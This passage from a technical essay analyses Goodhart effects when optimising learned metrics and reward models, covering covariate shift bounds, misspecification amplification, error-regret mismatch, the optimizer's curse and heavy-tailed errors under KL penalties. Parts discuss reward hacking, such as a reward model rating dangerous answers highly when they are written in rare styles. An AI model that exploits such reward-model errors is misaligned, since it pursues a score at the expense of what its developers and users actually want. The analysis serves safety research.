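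If the class has a fixed number of parameters and contains the true relationship, the prospects are better. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, generalise the variance calculation to a broad set of such models. "Covariate shift" means that the inputs change but the relationship between inputs and labels does not. Their result uses Fisher information, a matrix that describes how precisely data from a given distribution determine the parameters. Let I_S be this matrix for the training distribution and I_T the one for the distribution after the shift. With enough data, the excess loss after the shift is then, with high probability, at most a constant times

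Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹)/n,

apart from a logarithmic factor. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For the cubic, with the optimiser at x = 4, the trace is the same 166,060 as before. It is finite even though the density ratio is infinite, since no training example has x = 4. Ge and colleagues also prove that no other method improves on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

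Ge and colleagues argue that the well-specified case is increasingly relevant because large models can express so much that they are "approximately" well specified. This argument is weak when an optimiser can move outside the range where the approximation holds. The straight line is also approximately right between −1 and 1, where it explains 99.9% of the variation. The theorem also assumes that the data single out one best set of parameters. In a large neural network, many sets of parameters can usually fit the data equally well, so its I_S may have no inverse. Ge and colleagues also show that ordinary maximum likelihood is no longer the best choice once the model is misspecified.

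### A guarantee based on the largest error

Optimising a metric is safe, whichever source its errors come from, if the metric is within ε of the goal at every state the optimiser can reach. Let s* be the state with the highest goal value and ŝ the state with the highest metric value.

1. G(s*) ≤ M(s*) + ε, because the metric is within ε of the goal at s*.
2. M(s*) ≤ M(ŝ), because no state has a higher metric than ŝ.
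3. M(ŝ) ≤ G(ŝ) + ε, because the metric is within ε of the goal at ŝ.
4. Combining these, G(s*) ≤ G(ŝ) + 2ε.

However strong the optimiser is, it therefore loses at most 2ε compared with the best possible choice. The factor of two is necessary. If one state has a goal value of 0, another has a goal value of 2ε, and both have a metric value of ε, the optimiser may pick the worse state and lose 2ε.

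When x must stay between −1 and 1, the line's largest error is 0.04, so the loss is at most 0.08. The actual loss is zero, because x = 1 is the best choice by both the goal and the metric. When x can go up to 4, the largest error is 6.16 and the bound on the loss rises to 12.3, more than three times the difference between the best and worst outcomes. Choosing another line would not help much. Among lines through the origin, −0.2x has the smallest maximum error over the whole range, but its error is still 1.6 at both x = 2 and x = 4. Adding an intercept reduces the maximum error only to about 1.5.

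The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the proof uses the errors at only two states. Optimising the cubic fitted to 10,000 labels loses almost nothing, even though its standard error at x = 4 is 0.41, because the cubic is accurate near the peak and its errors at x = 4 are too small to make the optimiser choose that point.

Training minimises an average, so it does not provide this guarantee. The line's average squared error in the training range is 0.00023. A metric that was wrong by 6.16 on six states in a million and exact on the rest would have the same average, and an optimiser might well find those states.

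Minimising the largest error on the data instead is not a reliable remedy, as Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) show with a small example in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*. A single input has a label that is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, and the method must choose between predicting 0.25, which is correct, and 0.5. Once the data contain a 1, the largest error is 0.75 for the correct prediction and only 0.5 for the wrong one. The method then picks the wrong one however many labels it has, because the largest error mostly reflects noise. They note that guarantees about the largest error are possible for some classes of functions, but not for learning in general.

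### Misspecification amplification

Average error on the training distribution limits average error after the shift, but the limit loosens as optimisation pressure increases. Let C be the largest ratio of the shifted distribution's density to the training distribution's. No outcome becomes more than C times as likely, so the average squared error grows by at most a factor of C.

Amortila and colleagues apply this argument to both sources of error. Their model class F contains a finite number of functions, |F|, and all predictions and labels lie between −1 and 1. At least one function in the class is within ε of the truth everywhere. The developer fits the metric by least squares to n labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, its average squared error after the shift is then at most of order

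Cε² + C·log(|F|/δ)/n.

The first term comes from model insufficiency and the second from estimator error. Both grow in proportion to C, but only the second shrinks as n grows. The second term depends on n only through n/C, so when C is 100, a developer with 10,000 labels has roughly the same estimator error as one with 100 labels and no shift.

Their proof gives explicit constants, 3 for the first term and 56/3 for the second. With ε = 0.05, C = 100, a million functions and δ = 0.01, the first term is 0.75 and the second is about 34,400/n. Beyond about 46,000 labels, the first term is larger, and more labels cannot reduce it.

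The first term's dependence on C is surprising, because the class includes a function that is within 0.05 of the truth everywhere, and its squared error is at most 0.0025 after any shift. Amortila and colleagues show with the following construction that least squares can nevertheless pick a much worse function, an effect they call misspecification amplification. *Embedded Agency* had earlier described Goodhart's law in general as a "misspecification-amplifying effect".

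In their construction, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Every label is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, so the true value is 0.5 everywhere. The class has just two functions. With ε = 0.05 and C = 100, they are:

- a good function, which predicts 0.55 everywhere;
- a bad function, which predicts 0.5 for x above 0.01 and, say, 0.99 below it.

The good function has a squared error of 0.0025. The bad function is perfect on 99% of the inputs and wrong by 0.49 on the other 1%, so its average squared error is 0.0024. With unlimited data, least squares therefore chooses the bad function. If the inputs then shift to the interval from 0 to 0.01, where C is exactly 100, the bad function's squared error rises to 0.24, while the good function's stays at 0.0025. As the bad function's prediction in this interval approaches 1, its squared error after the shift approaches Cε², or 0.25.

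Amortila and colleagues allow any shift, even one chosen by an adversary, but in a Goodhart effect the optimiser causes the shift. The bad function is highest between 0 and 0.01, so keeping the 1% of outcomes it scores highest selects exactly this interval. This does no harm in their example, because the true value is 0.5 everywhere. Suppose instead that the true value and both functions are 0.1 lower in the interval. The errors stay the same, so least squares still picks the bad function, but the optimiser now moves from outcomes worth 0.5 to outcomes worth 0.4 while the metric rises from 0.5 to 0.89. This harm depends on the sign of the error. If the bad function had been too low in the interval by the same amount, least squares would have chosen it just as readily, but the optimiser would not have selected the interval.

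More data makes the result worse in this construction. The two functions' average errors are so close that with 10,000 labels least squares chooses nearly at random, picking the bad function about 56% of the time. With two million labels it picks the bad function about 98% of the time. This is model insufficiency even though the class contains a good function, because the fitting procedure settles on a poor one. The straight line differs because no line is close to the goal everywhere.

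Averaging the two functions, as one standard method does, reduces the squared error after the shift only to about 0.076, which is thirty times that of the good function. Amortila and colleagues give a regression method that avoids the amplification, but it requires the class to contain a function that is close to the truth everywhere. If the best function is close only on average, as the bad function is, any method that must return a member of the class will still amplify the error.

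### How large C becomes

If a reward model's training answers came from the same assistant that the developer later optimises, best-of-N limits C to N, so the average squared error under best-of-64 can be at most 64 times what it was in training. C can be much larger under reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the factor e^(score/β) allows C to be as high as e¹⁰, or about 22,000. In the straight-line example, C is infinite and the bound does not apply.

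The bound also doesn't settle which of its two terms is larger in a given case. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) reports simulations in which the model class is wrong and the inputs shift. In one of them, the training inputs are normally distributed around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the later inputs around 1.8 or 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.25. These shifts correspond to a C of about 11 and 29. Across the paper's settings, ordinary least squares remained competitive with methods that correct for the shift as long as the labels were few and noisy. With less noise, the bias from the wrong class mattered more and correction helped more. The formula would suggest this pattern, with estimator error dominating when labels are few and noisy and model insufficiency dominating as the noise falls. Fully reweighting the examples to match the new inputs did badly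 under the stronger shift, because large weights on a few examples inflated the variance.

### Error-regret mismatch

Reinforcement learning raises the same problem more generally, because an agent's choices determine which situations it meets next. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study when a low average error in the reward model ensures that the optimised agent behaves well. They measure an agent's behaviour, or policy, by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. They call it an error-regret mismatch when a reward model has a low error on the training distribution but leads to a policy with high regret.

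Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper, posted on the online forum LessWrong, gives the definitions and theorems. The training distribution D assigns a probability to each state-action pair. The reward model's average (not maximum) absolute error under D, as a share of the true reward's range, is ε. D is "safe" for given values of ε and L if regret is below L for every policy that is optimal for some reward model with an average error of at most ε.

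The first theorem shows that if D gives every state-action pair some probability, then for any L above zero there is an ε above zero for which D is safe. The reasoning is similar to that behind the 2ε guarantee. If the rarest pair has probability p, an average error of ε allows an error of at most ε/p on any single pair, so a small enough average error also keeps the largest error small.

Unfortunately, ε may have to be tiny. The paper proves that D is safe if

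ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of R) × (lowest probability under D) × L,

where R is the true reward, J is a policy's total reward, and γ is the factor by which each later step counts for less. This condition is at most a factor of √2 stricter than necessary. The range of J is never more than 1/(1 − γ) times that of R, so the right-hand side is at most the lowest probability times L, divided by √2. If the rarest pair has a probability of one in a million and the developer accepts a regret of 0.1, the average error must be below 0.00000007 of the reward's range.

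If the true reward belongs to the model class, more labels from D can bring the average error as close to zero as this condition requires, although the number needed may be impractical. Model insufficiency sets a floor on the average error, so if that floor is above the limit, no amount of data can meet the condition.

The negative result fixes ε in advance. If some policy has a regret of at least L, and D gives a total probability of less than ε to all the state-action pairs that this policy ever visits, then D is unsafe. This is because a reward model could give the maximum reward to all these pairs and be exactly right everywhere else. Its average error would be below ε, because it would be wrong on less than a fraction ε of the data and by no more than the full reward range. The policy would collect the maximum reward at every step, so it would be optimal for this reward model.

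Fluri's example is a chatbot whose reward model has learned to penalise answers to dangerous questions. Such answers can be written in many styles, and some will be very rare in the training data, such as answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. The reward model could rate these highly without a noticeable increase in its average error. Fluri turns this into a stronger statement, that every training distribution is unsafe if there are at least 1/ε policies (a hundred for ε = 0.01) that each have a regret of at least L and no two of them ever visit the same state-action pair. A distribution's probabilities can't add up to more than one, so it cannot cover all of these policies well.

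For optimisation without a penalty, the paper also gives a necessary and sufficient condition for D to be safe. For every problem and every L, there is a matrix such that D is safe exactly when multiplying the matrix by D's vector of probabilities gives entries that all exceed ε times the reward's range. But calculating the matrix requires the true reward, and a developer who had it would not need a reward model.

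Fluri acknowledges that these are worst-case results. A single bad reward model makes D unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it, and deep learning often does better than its worst case. He calls the results weak evidence that current techniques are not ready for high-stakes uses. This seems fair, since the theorems show that a reward model with low average error can still be bad, but not how often training produces one.

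### Penalties for drifting

The paper has one positive theorem about penalties for moving away from a reference policy. It requires that D gives every state-action pair some probability, that the penalty is continuous and smallest at the reference policy, and that the reference policy is not already optimal for the true reward once the penalty is included. Then there is an ε above zero for which every optimised policy has less regret than the reference policy. The theorem guarantees only an improvement on the reference policy, and ε may again be impractically small.

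The negative result still holds, in a slightly different form, for a penalty of any positive weight. If a deterministic policy has the worst possible regret of 1, then for any L between 0 and 1 there is a finite number K such that D is unsafe whenever it gives the pairs this policy visits a total probability of at most ε/(1 + K). K depends on the problem, the policy, L and the penalty. Without a penalty, a probability below ε was enough, so the penalty makes the condition for failure harder to meet but does not remove it.

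A calculation for an assistant with a KL penalty shows why. Suppose the starting model gives a certain bad answer once in ten billion tries, the penalty's weight β is 0.1, and the reward model scores every other answer zero. If the reward model gives the bad answer a score of 2.8, the optimised assistant will give it about 99% of the time. Yet an overrating of 2.8 on that answer adds less than a billionth of a point to the average error over the starting model's answers. As an answer becomes rarer, the score needed to overcome the penalty grows only logarithmically, while the answer's weight in the average error falls in proportion to its probability.

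Fluri and colleagues prove a version of this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a KL penalty and a reward model fitted to pairwise comparisons. They assume that the reference model gives every answer some probability, and that for each prompt it gives a sufficiently low probability to at least one answer whose true reward is below (1 − L) times the highest reward for that prompt plus L times the lowest. Comparisons of answers drawn from the reference model are then unsafe training data, whatever the mix of prompts. Fluri and colleagues expect real language models to meet these conditions, because such models put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of the possible answers.

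## Estimator error when the best of many candidates is chosen

Estimator error can mislead an optimiser even when it considers only answers like those in the data, because picking the answer with the highest score favours overrated ones. Even if the scores are right on average, the highest will usually be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, writing about decision analysts who rank projects by estimated value and pick the top one.

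### The optimizer's curse

Let μ be an option's true value and v its estimate. The estimates are unbiased, so each option's v would average to its μ if we repeated the estimation many times. Call the truly best option m, and the option with the highest estimate k. Then

μ_k − v_k ≤ μ_k − v_m ≤ μ_m − v_m.

The first inequality holds because v_k is at least as high as v_m, and the second because no option is truly better than m. The right-hand side averages zero, since the estimate of m is unbiased. The left-hand side is the decision-maker's surprise on learning the true value of the chosen option, so this surprise averages zero or less. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that sets out this proof, adds that the average is zero only if the best option is always chosen. The proof does not require the errors to be normally distributed or independent between options.

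With three options of equal true value and estimates with a standard error of 1, the chosen option's estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. If the true values differ, chance has less influence on the choice and this disappointment is smaller. When the true values are one standard error apart, it is 0.54 and the best option is chosen 73% of the time, according to Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007). The 2006 paper gave 0.22 because of a faulty simulation. At a spacing of three standard errors, the disappointment is 0.07 and the best option is chosen 98% of the time. The disappointment grows with the number of options, averaging about two standard errors with 30 equally good options and 3.24 with 1,000.

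If all the estimates are equally precise and nothing else distinguishes the options, picking the highest estimate is still the best available rule, so the disappointment does not mean the decision was wrong.

### A thousand candidates

Suppose the goal values of 1,000 independent candidates follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and each candidate's metric is its goal value plus independent noise from the same distribution. The metric then has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 4.6 on average. Goal and noise contribute equally to the variation in scores, so each contributes about 2.3 to the winning score on average, and half of the optimiser's effort is wasted on selecting for noise.

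If each score is an average of separate ratings, collecting four times as many ratings cuts the noise variance to a quarter.

| Noise variance | Winner's score | Part due to the goal | Part due to noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 0.25 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |
| 0 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 0 |

The winning score falls as the metric improves, so a developer who judged metrics by their top scores would prefer the noisiest.

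The winner's average goal is 3.24 times the correlation between goal and metric. That correlation is 0.71 in the first row and 0.89 in the second. With equal variances, choosing the best of 1,000 candidates by the noisy metric gives the same average goal as choosing the best of about 56 by a perfect metric. Reaching 3.24 with the noisy metric would take roughly 250,000 candidates, and a million would raise the average to 3.44. When the noise is normal and independent, adding candidates never lowers the winner's average goal, because the correlation stays the same while the expected maximum keeps growing.

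### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value, and to combine it with what the decision-maker knew beforehand. In the normal case this means multiplying each score by

goal variance / (goal variance + noise variance),

which is one half in the first row of the table. The winner's corrected score is 2.29, exactly its average goal.

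The correction can change the decision-maker's choice when some scores are noisier than others. When every score is equally noisy, it changes only the decision-maker's expectations. Suppose one answer scores 3 with a noise variance of 1, and another scores 2 with a noise variance of 0.25. The corrected scores are 1.5 and 1.6, so the second answer has the higher expected true value. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that picking the highest corrected score gives at least as much true value on average as picking the highest raw score.

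Both results assume that the decision-maker's prior beliefs match how true values arise. If the developer thinks the goal variance is 4 when it is 1, the factor is 0.8, and the developer expects 3.67 from a winner worth 2.29. With 1,000 candidates, the developer could notice the error because the scores would have a variance of 2 instead of the expected 5. Smith and Winkler suggest a hierarchical model, which also uses the estimates themselves, shrinking each one towards a mix of the prior average and the average estimate.

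A developer can also get an unbiased estimate by choosing the winner with one set of ratings and evaluating it with another. This needs no prior, but it leaves less data for making the choice. If the developer in the first row uses half the ratings to choose, the noise variance doubles and the winner's average goal falls from 2.29 to 1.87. Van Hasselt applied a similar idea to Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that updates the estimated value of an action using the highest estimate among the actions available next. This maximum is too high on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. His Double Q-learning picks the next action with one set of estimates and takes its value from another, learned from different data.

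### Portfolios

If the noise is independent of the goal, selecting by a noisy score can't do worse on average than picking at random, because a better candidate is at least as likely as a worse one to pass any threshold. But when the optimiser also sets how much to stake on each choice, as an investor's does, estimator error can make optimising worse than not optimising.

Mean-variance optimisation, the standard textbook method for choosing investments, maximises expected return minus a penalty for variance. It uses each asset's average return and variance, and the covariances between assets, all of which the investor has to estimate from past data. In 1989 Richard Michaud described such optimisers as maximisers of estimation error, because they put the most money into assets whose returns the data happen to overstate.

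A case with one risky asset shows how this can lose money. Let μ be the asset's average monthly return above cash, σ its standard deviation, and half the variance the penalty. The best holding is μ/σ², and its benefit over holding only cash is μ²/(2σ²). If the investor knows σ but estimates μ from n months of data, the average benefit is

μ²/(2σ²) − 1/(2n).

The second term is the loss from investing too much after lucky months and investing too little, or betting against the asset, after unlucky ones. With a μ of 0.5% and a σ of 8%, the benefit is negative until the investor has 256 months of data. Correlated assets make the problem worse. If two such shares have a correlation of 0.95, the optimiser reacts 39 times as strongly to an error in the difference between their estimated returns as to an error in the sum. Noise can therefore lead it to buy one share and bet against the other, even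 though their returns are closely correlated.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 such models, including several designed to reduce estimation error, with a rule that divides the money equally among the assets. Across seven datasets, none was consistently better than equal weights in return relative to risk or in the amount of trading required. Using figures calibrated to the US stock market, they calculated that the mean-variance method and its extensions would need around 3,000 months of data to outperform equal weights with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50.

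Equal weights are almost certainly not the best possible portfolio, but they involve no estimates, so all their error comes from model insufficiency. Mean-variance optimisation would eventually do better if data kept arriving from the same distribution, but it would need 3,000 months of data, and a stock market is unlikely to behave the same way for 250 years.

### When some scores are noisier than others

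The reassuring conclusion about normal noise was based on the assumption that every score was equally noisy, but a reward model will usually be less accurate on kinds of answers that had few labels in its training data.

Suppose 90% of the candidates are of familiar kinds, with a noise variance of 0.25, and 10% are of unfamiliar kinds, with a noise variance of 4. The goal has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both groups, and both the goal and the noise are normally distributed, with the noise unbiased. As the threshold on the metric rises, the average goal among the candidates above it increases to 1.49 at the top 4%, then falls to 1.08 at the top 0.4%. At that point, 96% of the remaining candidates are unfamiliar, and their high scores are mostly due to noise. The average then rises slowly, returning to 1.49 only at about the top 0.01%.

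Estimator error alone therefore caused overoptimisation, without bias, a missing term or extrapolation. The Bayesian correction removes the overoptimisation in this case. If the developer multiplies the familiar scores by 0.8 and the unfamiliar ones by 0.2, and selects on the corrected scores, the average goal value keeps rising as selection gets stronger. This correction requires knowing how noisy each score is, which cannot be determined from a reward model that returns a single number.

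*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses the same winner's curse in best-of-N and lists four ways the true reward can change as pressure grows: it can rise steadily, rise then fall, fall then rise, or fall from the start. A single peak makes it practical to search for the best amount of pressure. The example above turns twice, so it fits none of the four patterns. El-Mhamdi and Hoang saw a similar rise, fall and second rise in numerical calculations with log-normally distributed discrepancies, though they caution that the calculations may be unreliable.

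### Heavy-tailed discrepancies

Mixing precise and imprecise scores makes extreme errors more common than under a single normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study how tail thickness affects selection when the discrepancy between metric and goal is independent of the goal. They call the Goodhart effect weak if the correlation between goal and metric among the top scorers is close to zero, and strong if it is negative.

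The tail of the discrepancy distribution determines how far a passing candidate clears the threshold. A candidate with a low goal value needs a large discrepancy to pass.

- Under a normal distribution, the larger the discrepancy a candidate needs, the smaller the margin by which it typically exceeds that amount. Candidates with high goals therefore clear the threshold by more, and the correlation stays positive, although it shrinks.
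- Under an exponential distribution, the typical margin is the same whatever the goal, so the correlation is zero once the threshold is above the highest possible goal.
- Under a power law, in which the probability of exceeding x falls as a power of x, the typical margin grows in proportion to the discrepancy needed. Candidates with low goals clear the threshold by more, and the correlation becomes negative.

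For example, suppose the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the discrepancy exceeds x with probability (0.01/x)^2.5 for any x above 0.01. The discrepancy is nearly always tiny, and the correlation between goal and metric is 0.999 before selection. The average goal among selected candidates peaks at 0.99 when about the top 1% are selected. It falls to 0.84 for the top 0.01% and 0.64 for the top four in a million. With even stricter selection, it returns toward 0.5, the average without any selection, because an enormous discrepancy lets a bad candidate pass a high threshold almost as easily as a good one.

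El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb for such cases: the fraction kept should be no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation before selection. With a correlation of 0.9 the limit is the top 49%, and with 0.99 it is the top 14%. The rule is rough, since in the example it would stop at the top 5%, although the average goal keeps rising until about the top 1%. Even so, the correlation alone is a poor guide to how much selection is safe, because their corresponding estimate for a normal discrepancy at 0.99 allows selecting one candidate in about 50 billion.

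If the goal and the discrepancy both follow power laws, the outcome depends on which has the heavier tail. A very high score then almost always comes from one extreme component, not from two moderately large ones. If the goal has the heavier tail, that component is the goal and the correlation among the top scorers approaches 1, but if the discrepancy does, the correlation turns negative. This reversal can require very strong selection. In their illustration, where the discrepancy is very small, it appears only when selection keeps about one candidate in four million, far beyond what best-of-64 can reach.

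### When the discrepancy depends on the goal

If the discrepancy is independent of the goal, selection can at worst return the average goal to its starting level. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that there is no such lower limit without independence, even if the discrepancy has a mean of zero and the same small variance at every value of the goal. In their construction, the goal can be arbitrarily negative, and only the thickness of the discrepancy's tail varies with the goal. The tail is thickest where the goal is lowest, so selecting for the metric drives the average goal towards minus infinity.

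Majka and El-Mhamdi find that dependence matters much less if the goal and discrepancy are jointly normal. The average goal then changes in proportion to the threshold, and the direction never reverses. The average goal can fall as the threshold rises if the discrepancy varies more than the goal and is strongly negatively correlated with it. In that case, the goal and metric are negatively correlated from the start, which a developer could see in ordinary data.

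In their heavy-tailed case, where large discrepancies go with low values of the goal, the average goal falls towards its minimum faster as the threshold rises if the discrepancy's tail is lighter. With a tail exponent of 5 instead of 3, doubling a high threshold cuts the average goal to a sixteenth instead of a quarter. This is because, with a lighter tail, huge discrepancies occur only at very small values of the goal, so a high score is stronger evidence of a bad candidate. The rule that heavier tails are worse therefore applies to independent discrepancies and does not carry over to dependent ones.

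El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a case in which the metric has the right form but one wrong parameter. A recommender system adjusts what it shows a user in response to feedback, and the user's tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The metric underestimates this drift because it uses 50 instead of 5 for the parameter that sets how firmly the user holds to their original taste. Across 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the recommender, the metric and the goal have a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest metric scores only 986 on the goal, while the best available scores 56,539. If the wrong parameter came from too little data about users, this would be a Goodhart effect from estimator error, with a heavy-tailed discrepancy that depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider such a simple simulation compelling evidence about practice.

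### Heavy tails under a KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that even a KL divergence close to zero does not guarantee protection against rare, extreme errors. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution, policies can have an arbitrarily high average score and almost no KL divergence from the starting model while achieving the goal no better than that model does.

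Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. The starting model then produces an error above 1,000 once in a billion answers. An assistant that does so in 1% of its answers raises its average score by about 15 points, at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the starting model. If it instead produces errors above a million, one answer in 100,000 is enough for the same 15 points, and the KL divergence drops to 0.0003 nats. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, raising the average error by 15 points requires a KL divergence of at least 112 nats.

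Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the goal and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, then the average goal grows without limit as the penalty's weight approaches zero. With heavy tails, catastrophe is possible but not certain, because the harmful policies are one family among many with high penalised scores. They think training would more likely increase both the score and the KL divergence, which could still improve the goal.

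To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's text were approximately normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

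Random samples seldom reach the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's ordinary output, and Llama would almost never write it. Using it in 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama's ordinary output and raise the average score by only about 0.02. This is some evidence against catastrophic heavy tails in these two models. However, the search covered a tiny share of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and the measurements were of scores, not of the errors in them. They consider it unusual, though possible, for a light-tailed score to contain a heavy-tailed error.

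Even when the error has light tails, stricter selection can lower the average goal if the error depends on the goal. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the goal follows a standard normal distribution and the metric is exact except where the goal lies between −1 and 1, where it has unbiased normal noise with a variance of 4. The average goal among candidates that pass falls from 0.74 at a threshold of 1 to 0.32 at a threshold of 4, because mediocre candidates with noisy scores displace good ones with accurate scores. The limit at very high thresholds is 1, not zero as they report, since the noisy candidates most likely to pass are those at the top of the range. Their point still holds, because the limit would be infinite if the noise were independent of the goal.

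### Where independence is plausible

These theorems apply to any discrepancy, whatever its source. Maier and colleagues use this generality to argue that any trained system has errors that could cause a strong Goodhart effect, and that harm under strong optimisation is plausibly the default. The theorems show that such harm is possible, but its likelihood depends on tails and dependence, which can differ between the two sources of error.

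The assumption that errors are independent is most plausible when each candidate has its own ratings and those ratings contain random mistakes. It is less plausible for a reward model's estimator error, because all the scores come from one fitted function. The straight line with a slope of 1.00 instead of 0.94 overrates every long answer, but this never changes which of 1,000 answers has the highest score, so the shared error causes no optimizer's curse. A large network can be wrong in many more ways, and its errors can differ enough between answers that chance determines which one scores highest. These errors can also depend on features that affect the goal.

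A missing term fits the assumption even less well, because x determines both the straight line's error and the goal. Beyond x = 1.83, increasing x raises the error and lowers the goal.

The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, yet Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall under optimisation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happened because error and true quality are dependent. Answers selected for high error may have features that the reward model favours and people dislike. They also say that OpenAI's reward models could have had heavy-tailed errors, unlike the open ones.

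## Model insufficiency when terms, features or preferences are left out

With unlimited data, estimator error disappears and only model insufficiency remains. The effect of that insufficiency depends on whether the model lacks a term in its formula, an input that the goal depends on, or a way to represent people who want different things.

### Missing terms

The low-degree polynomial in Manheim and Garrabrant's example works well at first because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. A tangent line's error grows roughly with the square of the distance from the point where it touches the curve, and the best parabola's error grows roughly with the cube, so doubling the distance multiplies the line's error by about four and the parabola's by about eight. Adding terms widens the region in which the metric is accurate, but the error rises more steeply beyond it.

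Least squares fits the line with the lowest average squared error over the training distribution, so a different distribution produces a different line. If the developer spreads examples of G(x) = x − 0.1x³ evenly between −L and L, the best slope is 1 − 0.06L², which is 0.94 for L = 1, 0.76 for L = 2 and 0.46 for L = 3. If the model class contained G, least squares with unlimited data would produce the same function from any of these ranges.

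A wider range of examples improves the line's predictions but doesn't necessarily change the optimiser's choice. With L = 4, the slope is only 0.04, so the line predicts 0.16 at x = 4 instead of 3.76. But the slope is still positive, so the optimiser still chooses x = 4, where the goal's value is −2.4.

A missing term can cause problems even if no single feature takes an unusual value. Suppose x is the amount of technical detail in an answer and y is the number of examples. Both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, and they are independent and normally distributed. Each helps on its own, but an answer with a lot of both is hard to read, so the goal is x + y − xy. The best metric without the product term is x + y, which accounts for two thirds of the variance in the goal.

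| Candidates (N) | Winner's average metric | Winner's average goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.32 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | −0.23 |

With 1,000 candidates, the winner typically has a value of about 2.3 for each feature. About one answer in 90 has that much detail and about one in 90 has that many examples, but only about one in 9,000 has both. A developer who checked the features separately would see nothing very unusual.

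### Missing features

A metric can have the right formula for everything it counts and still omit something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a human, a robot and a world with L attributes. The human wants more of every attribute, but the robot's proxy counts only J of them, where J is less than L. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from rising together.

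In their illustration, a recommender system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being extremely hard. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each, and diversity and well-being at 6.4 each, for a utility of 18.8. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility first rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls to 14.1 by the time the proxy reaches its maximum, with revenue and engagement at 7.1 each and the other two at zero.

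The loss stops there because an attribute at zero has no more resources to release. The paper's main theorem covers cases where the loss does not stop. For example, suppose two attributes, a and b, cannot sum to more than 4, and each contributes 1 − e^(−value) to utility, but the proxy counts only a.

| a | b | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 6 | −2 | −5.4 |
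| 9 | −5 | −146 |

The theorem applies to any continuous proxy that rises with every attribute it counts and leaves out at least one other. Optimising the proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level u if two conditions hold. First, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact (closed and bounded) for every u, which loosely means that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

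Compactness fails if utility is a + b. The robot can then trade b for a indefinitely without losing utility, provided it wastes nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Without it, there is some incomplete proxy that a robot can optimise fully while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

The proof that the conditions are sufficient is short:

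1. Among the feasible states with utility of at least u, take the one with the highest proxy value. Compactness guarantees that it exists.
2. Lower an omitted attribute a little and spend the freed resources on a counted one. The proxy rises.
3. The new state has a higher proxy value than any state with utility of at least u, so its own utility must be below u.
4. A robot that keeps pushing the proxy towards its maximum must therefore end up in states with utility below u.

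This argument holds however the robot optimises, but it doesn't imply that the harm starts immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it adds per unit of resources. At a = 1 and b = 3, another unit of a is worth about 0.37 and a unit of b about 0.05, so trading b for a raises utility. At a = b = 2 the sensitivities are equal, and every further step lowers utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy made of the most sensitive attributes improves utility near the starting state, as long as the robot does not waste resources.

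In this model a person writes the proxy, so there is no estimator error. But developers often fit a metric to data because they cannot write a complete one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) attributes techniques that predict rewards from human feedback to the limits on what engineers can specify. So we need to ask how much of the theorem still holds when the metric is learned.

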